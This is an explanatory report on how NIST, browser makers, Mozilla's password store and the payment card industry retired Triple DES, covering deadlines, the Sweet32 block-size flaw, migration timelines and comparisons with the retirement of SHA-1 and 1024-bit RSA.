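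The final rules appeared on 21 March 2019. (Some popular accounts, including TechTarget's *What is Triple DES and why is it disallowed?*, put the deprecation in 2018, but that was only the draft.) They took effect on publication:

- Existing applications could continue to encrypt with three-key Triple DES until 31 December 2023, within the limit of 2^20 blocks.
- New applications could not use it for encryption at all.
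- After 2023 nobody covered by the rules could encrypt with it "unless specifically allowed by other NIST guidance".
- Decryption of existing data remained permitted, with no end date.

Similar dates applied to the cipher's other uses, such as encrypting keys, producing codes that reveal whether someone has altered a message, and generating random numbers. Barker and Roginsky did not provide for later exceptions for random number generation.

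The ban on new applications was stricter than normal deprecation, which still allows people to use a method. Under the ban, the number of systems awaiting replacement should only have fallen during the five years. But the rules did not define a new application, so an agency replacing part of an old system had to judge for itself whether the ban applied.

Public comments had no visible effect on the main numbers. The limit of 2^20 blocks did not change between the July 2017 draft and the final specification, and the end-of-2023 date did not change between the 2018 draft and the final rules. NIST accepted comments on the 2018 draft for seven weeks and posted them, but the list of changes in the final rules does not link any change to a comment. NIST was more open when it withdrew single DES in 2005 and printed its replies to the objections. It did not explain in the final Triple DES rules why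 it chose 2023 rather than 2021 or 2026.

### What the four statuses permit

The 2019 rules use four terms for the status of a method. The terms differ in what a user may do and who is responsible for the risk.

| Status | What the user may do | Who carries the risk | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Protect new data and read old data | NIST knows of no risk if the user follows its guidance | AES |
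| Deprecated | Protect new data | The user | Three-key encryption, March 2019 to the end of 2023 |
| Disallowed | Not protect new data | Does not arise | Two-key encryption; three-key encryption after 2023 |
| Legacy use | Only process data that is already protected | The user | Decryption with either form |

Under the first of these terms, NIST vouches for the method. Once NIST deprecates the method, it leaves the decision to the organisation that runs the system, which must determine how much risk it can tolerate and how to reduce it. Barker and Roginsky add that this risk increases over time, and that a user who finds it unacceptable should treat the method as disallowed without waiting for NIST. Leaving the decision to the user makes sense because an agency knows far better than NIST how much data it sends and how sensitive the data is. But "the user" means the agency, and a leak may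 mainly harm the people whose records it holds, who have no part in the decision.

The payment card industry's standards council, PCI SSC, told its members that deprecation is typically the first step towards disallowing a method. In practice, deprecation therefore works as a notice period, during which an organisation may keep using the method but knows it will have to stop and should be preparing to.

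Legacy use lets owners keep decrypting old data with a flawed cipher indefinitely, because forbidding decryption would protect nobody. An eavesdropper may have recorded encrypted traffic years ago, when the cipher still seemed safe, and can attack that copy whether or not the owner ever decrypts theirs. A ban would only lock owners out of their own archives. Barker and Roginsky (2024) explain this in a draft revision of the rules. They recommend telling users that the data may no longer be confidential and replacing any passwords or keys it contained. Software should treat such data as no better protected than data that was never encrypted.

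The draft is stricter about digital signatures, which show who approved a document. Someone who can forge signatures made with an outdated method could use one today to fake an approval. Software should therefore normally treat such a signature as invalid, even if it passes the check. It can make an exception where other records, such as local log files, show that nobody has altered the signature since the method was still considered sound. Allowing people to read old material is thus fairly harmless when the danger lies in the past, but it needs safeguards when they may still act on what they read.

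### Enforcement through the list of validated products

NIST relies on a testing programme for cryptographic modules, the parts of products that carry out encryption, rather than inspecting agencies' computers. Agencies must use modules that have passed, and NIST publishes a list of them. A vendor that wants to sell to the government therefore has a strong commercial reason to follow the rules, which also affect its other customers if their products use the same module.

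In June 2023, six months before the deadline, NIST announced that validated modules using Triple DES to protect new data would move to a historical list after 31 December. Agencies are not supposed to buy modules on that list, but they may keep using those they already have if they judge the risk acceptable.

The testing programme reduces the four statuses to two, approved and non-approved. In *NIST Releases Draft of SP 800-131A Rev3 for Upcoming Algorithm Transitions*, Archer (2024), who oversees compliance at SafeLogic, explains that a deprecated method still counts as approved if the user follows the conditions attached to it, while a disallowed one does not. So for almost five years, vendors could still list Triple DES encryption among a product's approved functions, until it lost that status on 1 January 2024. Although the policy was gradual, this change was abrupt for vendors, and it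 probably did more to make them act than the repeated advice to migrate.

Barker and Mouha warned that laboratory tests might not cover some requirements of the specification, and that whoever installed or used the product would then be responsible for meeting them. A laboratory can confirm that a module encrypts correctly, but the amount of data sent under one set of keys depends partly on the software around the module. A ban on a function is easier to enforce than a limit on how people use it, which is another reason why the data limit could only be temporary.

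NIST also withdrew the specification on 1 January 2024 "to reinforce the transition away from TDEA", according to another version of the notice. Triple DES was then no longer an approved block cipher. The document remains online for historical purposes, and NIST still tests implementations of the cipher because products that open old files need to decrypt them correctly. NIST has had to separately revise other standards that mentioned Triple DES. After a review that began in June 2024, it proposed removing the cipher from its standard for CMAC, a method of detecting altered messages.

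### Which weakness drove the decision

NIST retired the two forms of Triple DES in separate decisions. Popular summaries often merge these decisions, saying that Sweet32 and an inadequate key length together led NIST to retire the cipher.

| | Two-key Triple DES | Three-key Triple DES |
|---|---|---|
| Security strength | 80 bits or less | 112 bits |
| Minimum when NIST ended encryption | 112 bits | 112 bits |
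| Last day for new encryption | 31 December 2015 | 31 December 2023 |
| Ground for the decision | Key too weak | Block too small |

The July 2017 announcement is the best evidence of why NIST withdrew three-key Triple DES, because it started the process and gave reasons. NIST discussed only the block size and the attacks that exploit it. Its proposal to limit the data encrypted under each key fits that concern, since the limit makes collisions between ciphertext blocks rarer but does not lengthen the key. When Barker and Roginsky set out the schedule in 2019, they referred readers to this announcement.

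The 2019 rules are further evidence that NIST did not retire three-key Triple DES because of its 112-bit strength. Barker and Roginsky still listed RSA, a widely used method for digital signatures, as acceptable with a 2,048-bit key, which gives it the same estimated strength. They wrote that the 80-bit strength of Skipjack, another cipher that the government had once approved, was now inadequate, but they wrote nothing similar about three-key Triple DES.

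In their November 2017 bulletin, however, Barker and colleagues wrote that "brute force attacks on TDEA are practical and inexpensive", which would mean that people could find the keys by trying them. This may be one source of the popular account, but it cannot be right for three keys. A search takes about 2^112 operations, and NIST would hardly have allowed agencies to go on using a cipher that anyone could break cheaply. The sentence follows a passage on the fall of single DES and was most likely a slip. The rest of the bulletin deals with block size, but it also wrongly describes a collision as occurring between blocks encrypted under different sets of keys. The attack requires both blocks to be encrypted under the same set.

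NIST's general statements have probably added to the confusion. NIST introduced both the 2018 draft and the final rules as a response to new attacks, faster computers and possible future quantum computers, but this described the whole document, which covers many methods besides Triple DES. PCI SSC distinguished between the two forms but then blurred the distinction by writing that the three-key form was thought to provide about 112 bits of strength and that Sweet32 had changed this. Sweet32 allowed an attacker to recover plaintext without the keys, as PCI SSC acknowledged in a footnote about attacks of this type, but it did not make the keys easier to find.

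Key length would also have ended the use of three-key Triple DES, but later. NIST had long planned to require at least 128 bits of strength after 2030, which Triple DES could not provide. This plan fits the old promise that agencies could use the cipher through 2030. The block-size weakness brought the end date forward by seven years. The 2030 limit already affected some data in 2019. Barker and Roginsky gave the example of information that has to stay secret for 15 years, for which 112 bits of strength was not enough because the period ran past 2030.

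A single weakness was enough for NIST to retire Triple DES, so citing it as a combined failure wrongly suggests that NIST waited for several to accumulate. The three-key form still met the official minimum strength both when NIST deprecated it and when NIST disallowed it. That minimum measured how hard it was to find the key, and the flaw that ended the cipher's use did not make the key easier to find. The two-key form is a better example of a method failing a published threshold. NIST retired it through a planned increase in the minimum, which did not depend on anyone demonstrating an attack.

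### The 112-bit minimum since then

The minimum security strength for new data is still 112 bits. NIST published a draft third revision of its rules in October 2024 and accepted comments until 4 December, but it has not issued a final version. In a guide updated in 2026, the consultancy Encryption Consulting still lists the 2019 rules as current.

Under the draft, the minimum for block ciphers would rise to 128 bits on 1 January 2031, as planned. This would not retire another block cipher, because AES is the only one left and even its shortest key provides 128 bits. The increase would affect some older hash functions, which condense a file into a short fingerprint. The draft lists Triple DES as disallowed for encryption and drops the earlier allowance for exceptions in other NIST guidance.

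For today's digital signatures and the methods two computers use to agree on a key, Barker and Roginsky propose that a strength of 112 bits be deprecated after 2030 rather than disallowed. Large quantum computers would break these methods at any practical key length, so users will have to replace them anyway, and NIST wants to spare them two migrations in quick succession. In a separate draft, NIST proposes to disallow the methods altogether after 2035. Barker and Roginsky see no imminent danger to them at 112 bits, but would require the move to 128 bits if attacks became feasible, and advise prudent users to consider moving on the original schedule.

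## How long the migration took

Triple DES lost its approval for new encryption at the end of 2023. How long the move to AES had taken by then depends on which of four reasonable starting points one uses.

| Starting point | Time to 31 December 2023 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of AES, November 2001 | 22 years 1 month | How long did Triple DES survive beside a better approved cipher? |
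| Sweet32, 24 August 2016 | 7 years 4 months | How long did NIST permit it after a demonstrated attack? |
| NIST's announcement, 11 July 2017 | 6 years 5 months | How much warning did users get? |
| Final rules, 21 March 2019 | 4 years 9 months | How long did users have once the date was certain? |

For most of the 22 years the migration took, nobody was trying to finish it. NIST had told agencies they could use Triple DES through 2030, so an agency still running it in 2015 was following the plan. That period is a fair measure of how long an older method can last when its successor is available and nobody has set an early end date.

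The time since Sweet32 matters most to people whose data was at risk, but it is longer than the period of danger for users who followed NIST's rules. In November 2017, NIST cut the data limit to 8 MB per set of keys, and matching encrypted blocks are very rare below that limit. The danger therefore lasted about 15 months for users who complied, and for everyone else it lasted until they stopped sending large amounts of data with the cipher.

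NIST's announcement warned of the withdrawal but gave no date. The draft rules of July 2018 were the first to name the end of 2023. An organisation that acted on the draft had nearly five and a half years to prepare, and one that waited for the final rules had four years and nine months. For anyone planning a similar withdrawal, the second figure shows how much time NIST allowed, but the work may have needed more or less.

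The choice of end point is also open, since 31 December 2023 was a deadline for US federal agencies and their suppliers. Google removed Triple DES from Chrome more than two years before that date, while Firefox was still using Triple DES to encrypt saved passwords 21 months after the deadline.

### Removal from software, 2016 to 2021

The first removals came within days of Sweet32. The OpenSSL developers had coordinated their release with the researchers, and the new version included Triple DES only if users enabled weak ciphers when compiling it. Bhargavan and Leurent reported that Apple disabled the cipher on icloud.com and advised its customers to do the same on their own sites. They also reported that Akamai, which delivers web pages for other companies, promised its customers an option to drop it. The OpenVPN developers, they wrote, decided to warn people who used 64-bit ciphers and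 to change keys after every 64 MB by default. At that limit, the chance that two blocks encrypted under the same key will match is about 1 in 500,000.

Version 1.3 of TLS, published in 2018, has no Triple DES option. Existing connections were unaffected, since browsers and servers could keep using older versions, but every server that moved to the new version gained a way to connect without the old cipher. In October of that year, Kaduk and Short (2018), in *Deprecate Triple-DES (3DES) and RC4 in Kerberos*, advised against using both ciphers in Kerberos, a protocol that organisations use to log people in to their networks. They wrote that software "SHOULD NOT" include them, which in internet standards is strong advice but not a ban.

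Microsoft could move faster with its online office service because it ran the servers. According to Microsoft's *Technical reference details about encryption*, Microsoft 365 stopped supporting Triple DES connections on 31 October 2018 and disabled them on 28 February 2019. Microsoft ended support for TLS 1.0 and 1.1 on the same day it ended support for Triple DES, but only began to disable them for most customers two years later, presumably because far more customers depended on them.

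One part of the service, Microsoft's calling and messaging product Skype for Business, needed longer. In April 2019, Arimoto (2019) told customers that it would drop Triple DES on 10 July. Three kinds of older client relied on Triple DES, including the software on a line of desk phones, and customers had twelve weeks to update or replace these clients.

Browser makers were the last to drop Triple DES. Mozilla had tried to remove it from Firefox in about 2017, but Firefox still supported it four years later. Google began by measuring how many servers supported nothing better. In February 2020, Benjamin (2020) announced in *PSA*, a notice to Chrome's developers, that Chrome would first try to connect without Triple DES and would offer it in a fallback connection only if that attempt failed, so no site would stop working.

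In April 2021, almost none of Chrome's connections used Triple DES. Benjamin, in *Intent to Remove* (2021), reported its share as 0.00% and proposed removing it from version 93. Colleagues endorsed the plan within two days. Companies with old internal servers could switch the cipher back on through an administrative setting, but only until version 95 in October. Google's *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 93* confirms that the removal went ahead. Mozilla announced on 5 October 2021, in *Securing Connections*, that Firefox 93 disabled Triple DES by default, though users could still get it by manually enabling the obsolete versions of TLS.

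Some servers did break. Oracle has a support page for customers who could no longer reach one of its web servers after updating to Chrome 93, although the server still worked in Firefox and Internet Explorer. Cases like this make browser makers hesitate to go first, because a user whose bank opens in one browser but not another will probably blame the browser.

### How far use had fallen

A share that rounds to 0.00% is less than one connection in 20,000. Google's figure in 2016 was 1.1%, so use in Chrome fell at least 200-fold in five years.

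Some of this fall comes from the change in measurement. The 2016 figure included servers that supported AES but preferred Triple DES. After the 2020 change, Chrome no longer offered Triple DES on the first attempt, so those servers chose AES and dropped out of the count. In *Request for position*, Christensen (2021), an Apple engineer, made a related objection. The opening messages from Safari and Firefox still listed Triple DES, but Chrome's did not, and Christensen suggested that this might be why Chrome recorded no use of it. Benjamin agreed that the figure was an artefact of the new method, but said the new method was more accurate. It is more accurate for deciding whether to remove a cipher, because the servers that matter are the ones that would become unreachable.

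Firefox still offered Triple DES openly, and Mozilla's *only allow 3DES ciphersuites when deprecated TLS is enabled*, the record of the change in Firefox 93, describes the cipher's remaining share as very small. The developers assumed that it came from old devices that nobody could upgrade and from servers that "bafflingly" chose Triple DES when both sides supported something better.

Surveys that count the servers still supporting Triple DES do not measure how much it is used. An operator who enabled AES did not have to disable Triple DES, as Benjamin pointed out, and modern browsers would never use it on that server. In 2016, support was already far more common than use.

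Benjamin attributed much of the decline to a different campaign, in which browser makers disabled TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020. Servers using Triple DES were largely the same ones that used those versions, so an operator who upgraded to TLS 1.2 to stay reachable got AES as well. In Benjamin's words, Triple DES had been "the price we paid to get rid of RC4", and the retirement of the old protocol versions then removed most of the remaining use of Triple DES.

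Benjamin argued for removal by citing two attacks, Sweet32 and an older one on the way TLS used CBC, and the amount of computation the cipher required. On a fast desktop computer, Triple DES processed 32 MB a second, while AES processed 5.6 GB a second with the processor's dedicated circuits and 159 MB without them. On phones, the extra computation drained the battery. Benjamin did not include NIST's deadline among his reasons. The deadline may have influenced the people who ran the servers, but web browsers would probably have dropped Triple DES at about the same time without it.

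### What slowed the change

Old standards required Triple DES. One reason the IETF gave for retiring TLS 1.0 was that it required software to implement a form of the cipher. The change log in Dierks and Rescorla (2005), a draft revision of TLS 1.0, has an entry for 14 February 2002 that makes a Triple DES option the mandatory one, less than three months after NIST approved AES.

How much such requirements mattered is doubtful. Benjamin called the mandatory ciphers in TLS "mostly fiction" because developers ignored them, and noted that nobody can edit an internet standard after publication. Browser developers were surely ignoring them by 2021. The requirement had a more lasting effect in the early 2000s, because developers who wanted their product to connect with everyone else's had one cipher they could count on others to support. They built it into operating systems and devices that people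 kept for decades.

Old operating systems were a serious obstacle to removing RC4 from Kerberos. Kaduk and Short explain that Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 supported only RC4 and single DES in Kerberos, and that administrators often could not list every machine on their network, so they feared that disabling RC4 would cut off computers they did not know about. Triple DES was much easier to remove because Windows had never used it in Kerberos, and the two other main versions of the software had supported AES since 2005 or earlier. Kaduk and Short expected systems with Triple DES but without AES to be "quite rare".

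Yet Kerberos kept Triple DES as a recommended option until the same document removed both ciphers in 2018, about 13 years after nearly everyone who used it could have switched. Dependence can't explain much of that delay. Kaduk and Short also found that the block-size weakness was limited, since a coincidence reveals only a couple of blocks, and wrote that some sites might accept the risk. The delay more likely happened because the cipher was causing no visible trouble and nobody had a pressing reason to write the document.

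Hardware is harder to migrate than software. An administrator can update a program in minutes, but a desk phone or an industrial controller may have its cipher in a chip or in software that the manufacturer no longer maintains. Mozilla suspected that outdated devices like these accounted for most of the remaining Triple DES connections, so it let users turn the cipher back on rather than make the devices unreachable from Firefox. Payment terminals and cash machines pose the same problem on a much larger scale.

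When two computers stop using a cipher for their connections, nothing remains to convert, because each connection has its own keys and ends within hours or days. Stored data is different, because a file encrypted in 2005 stays encrypted with the same cipher until its owner decrypts it and encrypts it again with a new one. Software must therefore still be able to read files in the old cipher after it stops writing them, and may need to do so for as long as any unconverted file exists.

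### Cryptographic agility and its cost

Cryptographic agility is a general remedy for slow migrations. It means building a system so that its operators can replace one cipher with another without redesigning the rest. Each message or file carries a label naming its cipher, and the software uses the cipher named. In the 2019 rules, Barker and Roginsky urged developers and organisations to plan for agility in preparation for the rise of the minimum strength to 128 bits and the move to methods that can withstand quantum computers.

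Firefox's password store is a good example of how long a migration can take when code is written for only one cipher. The code that encrypts saved logins always used Triple DES. A developer filed a request with Mozilla to change this, *PK11SDR_Encrypt and PK11SDR_Decrypt hardcode 3DES*, 22 years before it was completed in 2025. The developer had noticed that each encrypted login already carried a label for its cipher, so the format allowed for alternatives. But the decrypting function ignored the label, and the encrypting function did not let programmers choose another cipher.

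The request then sat almost untouched for two decades. An early reply gave it low priority, saying "No one is asking for this, AFAIK." In 2023, the year of NIST's deadline, another developer asked whether it was time to act, and someone started a solution but abandoned it. A new contributor finished the job in 2025. The encryption function needed an extra setting, so every program that called it needed a matching change. Firefox 141 included the new code, but it was switched off.

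Developers then had to decide what to do with the passwords that users had already saved. In Mozilla's *Enable AES support for encrypting logins with the SDR*, a reviewer asked whether the cipher would change only for new logins, and was told that Firefox should convert the old ones at the same time. Otherwise, a password that its owner never changed would have stayed encrypted with Triple DES indefinitely. Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2025) announced the switch to AES in version 144, on 14 October.

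The delay probably did little harm. Exploiting the block-size weakness requires gigabytes of data encrypted under one key, and a list of saved passwords is tiny. AES already separately protected the copies that users synchronised between devices. Of the 22 years, the code and the conversion took months once someone took on the task. The request waited for the other two decades, mostly because no failure or deadline had put it ahead of others.

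TLS, in contrast, has always let the browser and server negotiate the cipher, so either side can add a new one without waiting for the other. AES could therefore take over nearly all web traffic while Windows XP machines kept connecting with Triple DES or RC4.

Bhargavan and Leurent object that the same flexibility keeps old ciphers in use. Adding a cipher disrupts nobody, but removing one may cut off some users, so developers rarely remove them. Agile software ends up with a few strong ciphers and many weak ones kept for compatibility. In 2016 OpenSSL supported five versions of TLS and hundreds of combinations of algorithms, many of which included weak ones. Attacks such as FREAK and Logjam had exploited weak algorithms kept this way.

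The objection is right about support. Google's encryption library keeps Triple DES for anyone who requests it by name, according to BoringSSL's *Disable TLS_RSA_WITH_3DES_EDE_CBC_SHA by default*. But the objection is a weak argument against agility, because actual use on the web, where developers could swap ciphers, fell to nearly nothing within five years of Sweet32. Developers could not swap ciphers in Firefox's password store, and every login saved there on a desktop computer depended on Triple DES until 2025.

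Cryptographic agility, the ability to switch between algorithms and protocol versions, needs a separate process for removing old ones. TLS 1.3 still lets the client and server negotiate a cipher, but from a shorter list. The abstract of the IETF's RFC 8996, which retired TLS 1.0 and 1.1, argues that removing old versions leaves attackers fewer targets and administrators fewer chances to make mistakes.

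Benjamin described Google's three-step process for Chrome to colleagues who wanted louder warnings. The browser first marked weak options as obsolete in a panel that website developers can open. Google then waited while operators replaced their servers, and set a date only after use had fallen. Benjamin also wanted operators to go directly to a modern configuration, "rather than hopping from discouraged thing to marginally less discouraged thing", which had happened when servers moved from RC4 to Triple DES.

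NIST worked in the opposite order, setting a deadline to make Triple DES use fall. This suits NIST because it can tell federal agencies what to do. Waiting suits browser makers because one that moves too early loses users to its competitors. Waiting for use to fall avoids most of the breakage, but it lets the slowest server operators determine the timing. It also would not have worked for the password store, where use could not fall until Mozilla changed the code.

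### SHA-1 and 1024-bit RSA

Other retirements have taken even longer. SHA-1 is a hash function that makes fingerprints of files, which digital signatures rely on. If someone can make two files with the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. In 2005 the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues described a way to find such pairs faster than by chance. Researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first pair in February 2017. In December 2022 NIST announced that agencies should stop using SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 25 years after Wang's method was described and almost 14 years after the first pair was produced.

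As with Triple DES, some uses of SHA-1 ended much sooner than others. The most exposed uses went early, and those that were safer or harder to measure account for much of the total time. NIST barred SHA-1 from most new digital signatures after 2013, and Microsoft stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates, the signed files that prove a server's identity, in June 2016. Both steps came before anyone had publicly produced two different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash. Chrome took longer to drop the SHA-1 signatures that servers make while setting up a connection. It moved them to the fallback together with Triple DES in 2020, but a year later Benjamin proposed a removal date only for Triple DES, because the figures for SHA-1 were harder to interpret.

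NIST withdrew 1,024-bit RSA keys before they were broken. RSA's security depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product forms part of the public key. When NIST raised its minimum security strength from 80 to 112 bits in 2014, 1,024-bit keys fell below it, and agencies needed at least 2,048 bits for new signatures. At that time nobody had publicly factored an RSA number close to 1,024 bits.

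*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that the public record for factoring RSA numbers, 829 bits since 2020, was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September 2026 with the company's coding agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with the company's AI model, Claude. According to the report, the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of these processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. Agencies that followed NIST's rule had stopped signing with these keys by the start of 2014, more than 12 years before the new records.

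NIST could withdraw 1,024-bit RSA early because it had a schedule for raising the minimum strength, and published factoring records let anyone follow the shrinking margin. The danger from Triple DES's small blocks was just as easy to calculate, but the minimum strength did not cover block size, so no planned increase would have addressed it. The RSA withdrawal was still incomplete, because the 2019 rules let agencies check old signatures made with 1,024-bit keys and nobody outside government had to stop using them.

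## Why payment systems kept Triple DES longer

Banks, shops and card networks did not have to follow NIST's dates for Triple DES. According to ISO's specification of algorithms for financial services (2025), the payment industry still relied mainly on the cipher in November 2025, nearly two years after federal agencies had to stop encrypting with it. Much of the industry's equipment encrypts very little data under each key, so the block-size flaw that led NIST to act hardly affects it.

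### Where card payments use the cipher

When a customer types a PIN into a shop's terminal, the terminal encrypts it and sends it to the acquirer, the company that processes the shop's card payments. The PIN then passes through a card network to the issuer, the bank that provided the card. Different keys protect different stages of this route. Between stages, a tamper-resistant computer called a hardware security module decrypts the PIN and encrypts it again under the next key. *Implementing ISO Format 4 PIN Blocks* (2021), the PCI Security Standards Council's guide to moving PINs to AES, describes how a master key in each module protects other keys, which in turn protect the keys that encrypt PINs.

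Chip cards also hold secret keys, which the issuer has loaded before it sends out the card. The card uses these keys during each payment to prove that it is genuine. EMVCo, which maintains the chip card specifications, describes both Triple DES and AES as options for encrypting keys and PINs during loading.

### A new definition of strong cryptography

PCI SSC, which the major card networks founded, writes the payment card industry's security standards. After NIST's announcement in 2017, PCI SSC told companies that its definition of "strong cryptography" depended on acceptance by authorities such as NIST. Once those authorities fully disallowed Triple DES, the cipher would no longer qualify. But PCI SSC expected exceptions for PIN hardware to be phased out over a longer period, and advised companies to start planning to replace Triple DES everywhere else.

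By the time NIST's ban took effect, the PCI Security Standards Council had changed its definition of strong cryptography. Version 4.0 of PCI DSS, its main card-data standard, sets a minimum effective key strength of 112 bits and recommends 128, without naming particular ciphers. The Council's *Does TDEA meet the requirements of "strong cryptography"* points out that NIST's ban covers US federal systems, and that Triple DES with three keys can still provide 112 bits if companies manage the keys properly. The three-key form could therefore still qualify after 2023. Like NIST's minimum strength, the new definition does not cover block size.

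PINs come under a separate, more lenient standard. According to the copy in Securitm's *PIN Security Requirements*, it approves AES and Triple DES for PINs sent to the issuer, and allows Triple DES with either two or three keys. The two-key form is weaker and would fail the 112-bit test for other card data, but it is allowed for PINs because each key encrypts so little.

### One PIN, one block, one key

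A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values. If terminals encrypted PINs directly under a shared key, an attacker could build a table of the encrypted values and look up any PIN. Terminals therefore combine the PIN with other data before encrypting it. In one standard format, the terminal XORs the padded PIN with digits from the account number, so the same PIN gives different results on different cards. The result, called a PIN block, is 64 bits long, the same size as a Triple DES block.

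Many terminals also use a new key for every payment, under a scheme called DUKPT (derived unique key per transaction). The acquirer derives an initial key for each terminal from a base key. The terminal uses the initial key to calculate the key for each payment, and the acquirer's security module can calculate the same key from the base key. Sweet32 requires two matching blocks encrypted under the same key, so it doesn't work when each key encrypts only one PIN block.

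Suppose a shop's terminal handles 500 PINs a day and a link between two large processors carries 1,000 a second. The table shows how long each would take to reach NIST's limit of 2^20 blocks and the birthday bound of 2^32.

| Use of keys | Time to 2^20 blocks | Time to 2^32 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal with a new key for each payment | Never | Never |
| Terminal with one fixed key | 5.7 years | 23,500 years |
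| Processor link with one fixed key | 17 minutes | 50 days |

The busy link would need regular key changes, but the shop terminal would stay far below the birthday bound even with a fixed key. The comparison slightly overstates the risk to PINs, because terminals encrypt each PIN block separately instead of chaining it to the previous one. Two matching ciphertext blocks would reveal only that the same PIN block had been sent twice.

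Fixed keys are also more dangerous because they make the van Oorschot and Wiener attack on two-key Triple DES much more rewarding, though no easier. ISO explains that an attacker who succeeded against terminals with a new key for each payment would learn one PIN from a random payment. The same work against terminals with fixed keys would reveal a key that had encrypted many PINs.

ISO therefore accepts that companies can keep using the two-key form where they use each key once or change keys frequently. It makes a similar point about chip cards, which use a new key to produce a single code for each real-time authorisation. By this reasoning, the industry faces no immediate danger and can replace Triple DES as opportunities arise. EMVCo also considers the two-key form sufficient for chip cards.

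Fraud figures also suggest that banks had more urgent problems. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of Payments System Regulation 5. Cryptography and Fraud Prevention* (2026), about 90% of the value of fraud on Australian cards in 2024 came from payments without the card present, mostly online. Replacing Triple DES in shop terminals would have done little to prevent that fraud.

### Why the exception cannot last

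Using each key once limits the damage from small blocks, but it cannot raise the strength of Triple DES above 112 bits. A company that needs more has to replace the cipher, whereas with AES it could move from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit one. ISO already expects at least 128 bits in new systems. Using each transaction key once also doesn't protect long-lived keys, such as the base key for a group of terminals. Anyone who found that key could calculate the transaction keys that depend on it.

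Payment hardware is also slow to replace. In 2023, 250 million payment terminals and 3.2 million cash machines were in service worldwide, according to *PKI and PQC Strategy for Payment Card Industry*, by King of the PCI Security Standards Council. Security modules also last for years. The council's *Extension of PCI PTS HSM v4 Security Requirements* (2026) extended approvals of one generation of modules to April 2028 and of the next to April 2033.

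Many newer devices can run AES, but they still need AES keys. The industry treats a key as no stronger than the weakest key that has ever encrypted it, so an AES key sent to a terminal under Triple DES doesn't count as full strength. *Migration to AES Protected Payments* (Kisley, Langford and Bowles, 2023), presented at a PCI SSC meeting, said that operators would have to visit their terminals or return them to the factory unless a pending standard made remote upgrades possible. Message formats also need to change, because an AES PIN block is 128 bits long and the field for it in older payment messages holds only 64.

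ISO considers 10 to 15 years a realistic time for such a migration. PCI SSC's guide to AES PIN blocks sets out the consequence as a simple inequality:

X + Y < Z

When to start replacing a cipher depends on how long the data must stay secret, how long the migration takes, and how long the current cipher will remain secure. If the migration takes 10 years, a company that waits for evidence of danger will start about a decade too late. Someone has to set a deadline while the old cipher still seems safe, and an exception makes the deadline harder to justify.

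### Interim measures and suspended dates

PCI SSC's advice after 2017 included measures for systems that could not move to AES immediately. For protocols such as TLS, it recommended changing keys every 256 transactions or every day, whichever came sooner, and always well before a key had encrypted 32 GB. If a transaction took 4 kB, 256 of them would total 1 MB, an eighth of the limit that NIST soon adopted. Companies could also encrypt the data with AES before sending it over a Triple DES connection. PCI SSC acknowledged that forcing early key changes countered Sweet32 but did not strengthen the cipher. A system that offered Triple DES would normally fail security scans, but its owner could document how other measures had reduced the risk.

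The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Modifications to PCI PIN Security Requirements* (2018) banned fixed Triple DES keys for protecting PINs from 1 January 2023, in terminals and between the computers that process payments. Those computers also had to be able to decrypt AES PIN blocks from the same date, and to produce them from January 2025. This would have required support for AES but not its use.

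In March 2021, the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Announces Suspension of ISO Format 4 Pin Block Support Dates* (2021) withdrew the dates for supporting AES after feedback from the industry. It called the migration a major effort and promised revised dates later. Version 3.1 of the PIN standard contains no such dates. PCI SSC kept the ban on fixed keys, which made Triple DES tolerable, but no longer had a date for supporting AES.

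The effect on the migration was mixed. Kisley and colleagues reported in 2023 that the card networks had published neither a requirement to use AES nor an end date for Triple DES. Respondents to their informal poll said that progress in Canada depended on the card networks, and French respondents named the lack of a global requirement as an obstacle. Yet French and Dutch companies were roughly keeping to the original dates. Kisley and colleagues said that without further action, completion in 2031 was "the good case", and they argued for mandates. They work for companies that make payment and security equipment and would profit from mandates, but the suspended dates support their argument.

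Companies also gain little by moving early. If an acquirer adopts AES before the next organisation in the chain, its security module must convert each PIN back to Triple DES. The exception is only one cause of delay. Legal liability may put some pressure on companies to switch, as Kisley and colleagues noted. In 1998, the year after the first public search for a DES key succeeded, a German court ordered a bank to repay a customer's stolen money because DES was "out of date and not safe enough" for bank cards.

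### What remained in 2025 and 2026

The rules are now stricter for new equipment than for old. ISO says companies should not use Triple DES in new systems but lets existing systems continue to encrypt with it. (NIST's "legacy use" is narrower and covers only data that is already protected.) PCI SSC requires terminals approved under its 2016 or later standards to support AES PIN blocks. Its 2025 standard also requires a terminal's own security keys, such as those that check its software, to have at least 128 bits of strength, which rules out Triple DES (Malone, 2025, *Just Published*). For chip cards, EMVCo leaves the choice of cipher to the market and will support two-key Triple DES as long as there is demand.

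Card payments in Australia still used Triple DES to encrypt data in June 2025, according to *Australian Payments Network*, a Reserve Bank of Australia submission to the competition regulator. The bank described the cipher as fit for purpose in the short term but unlikely to remain secure in the longer term, mainly because of quantum computers.

Australia's banks and processors voted on 23 April 2026 to start introducing AES in 2027 and generally end Triple DES in 2030, according to the *Payments Monitor Newsletter* (2026) from AusPayNet, the industry body leading the change. The programme covers 55 issuers, 25 acquirers, 970,000 terminals and 25,200 cash machines, but does not directly affect the cards, according to AusPayNet's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) Migration*. AusPayNet's *The Quantum Leap* (2026) describes a pilot planned for 2026 that would use AES on the acquirers' side,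 while the card networks would convert PINs to Triple DES for the issuers.

The deadline may still slip. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Payments System Board Update* (2026) reaffirmed a target of December 2030, but the bank's review found that many organisations doubted they could finish on time. They cited competing priorities, the number of devices and conflicting official guidance. The bank has not made the migration a legal requirement. The Reserve Bank of Australia (2026) plans to publish its regulatory priorities by the end of 2026 and consult further on them by mid-2027.

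### Different dates for different uses

The same flaw justified retiring Triple DES earlier on the web, where one key could encrypt gigabytes of data, than in payment terminals that use a new key for each PIN block. But the later date is reasonable only for terminals that change their keys, so someone has to check that they do.

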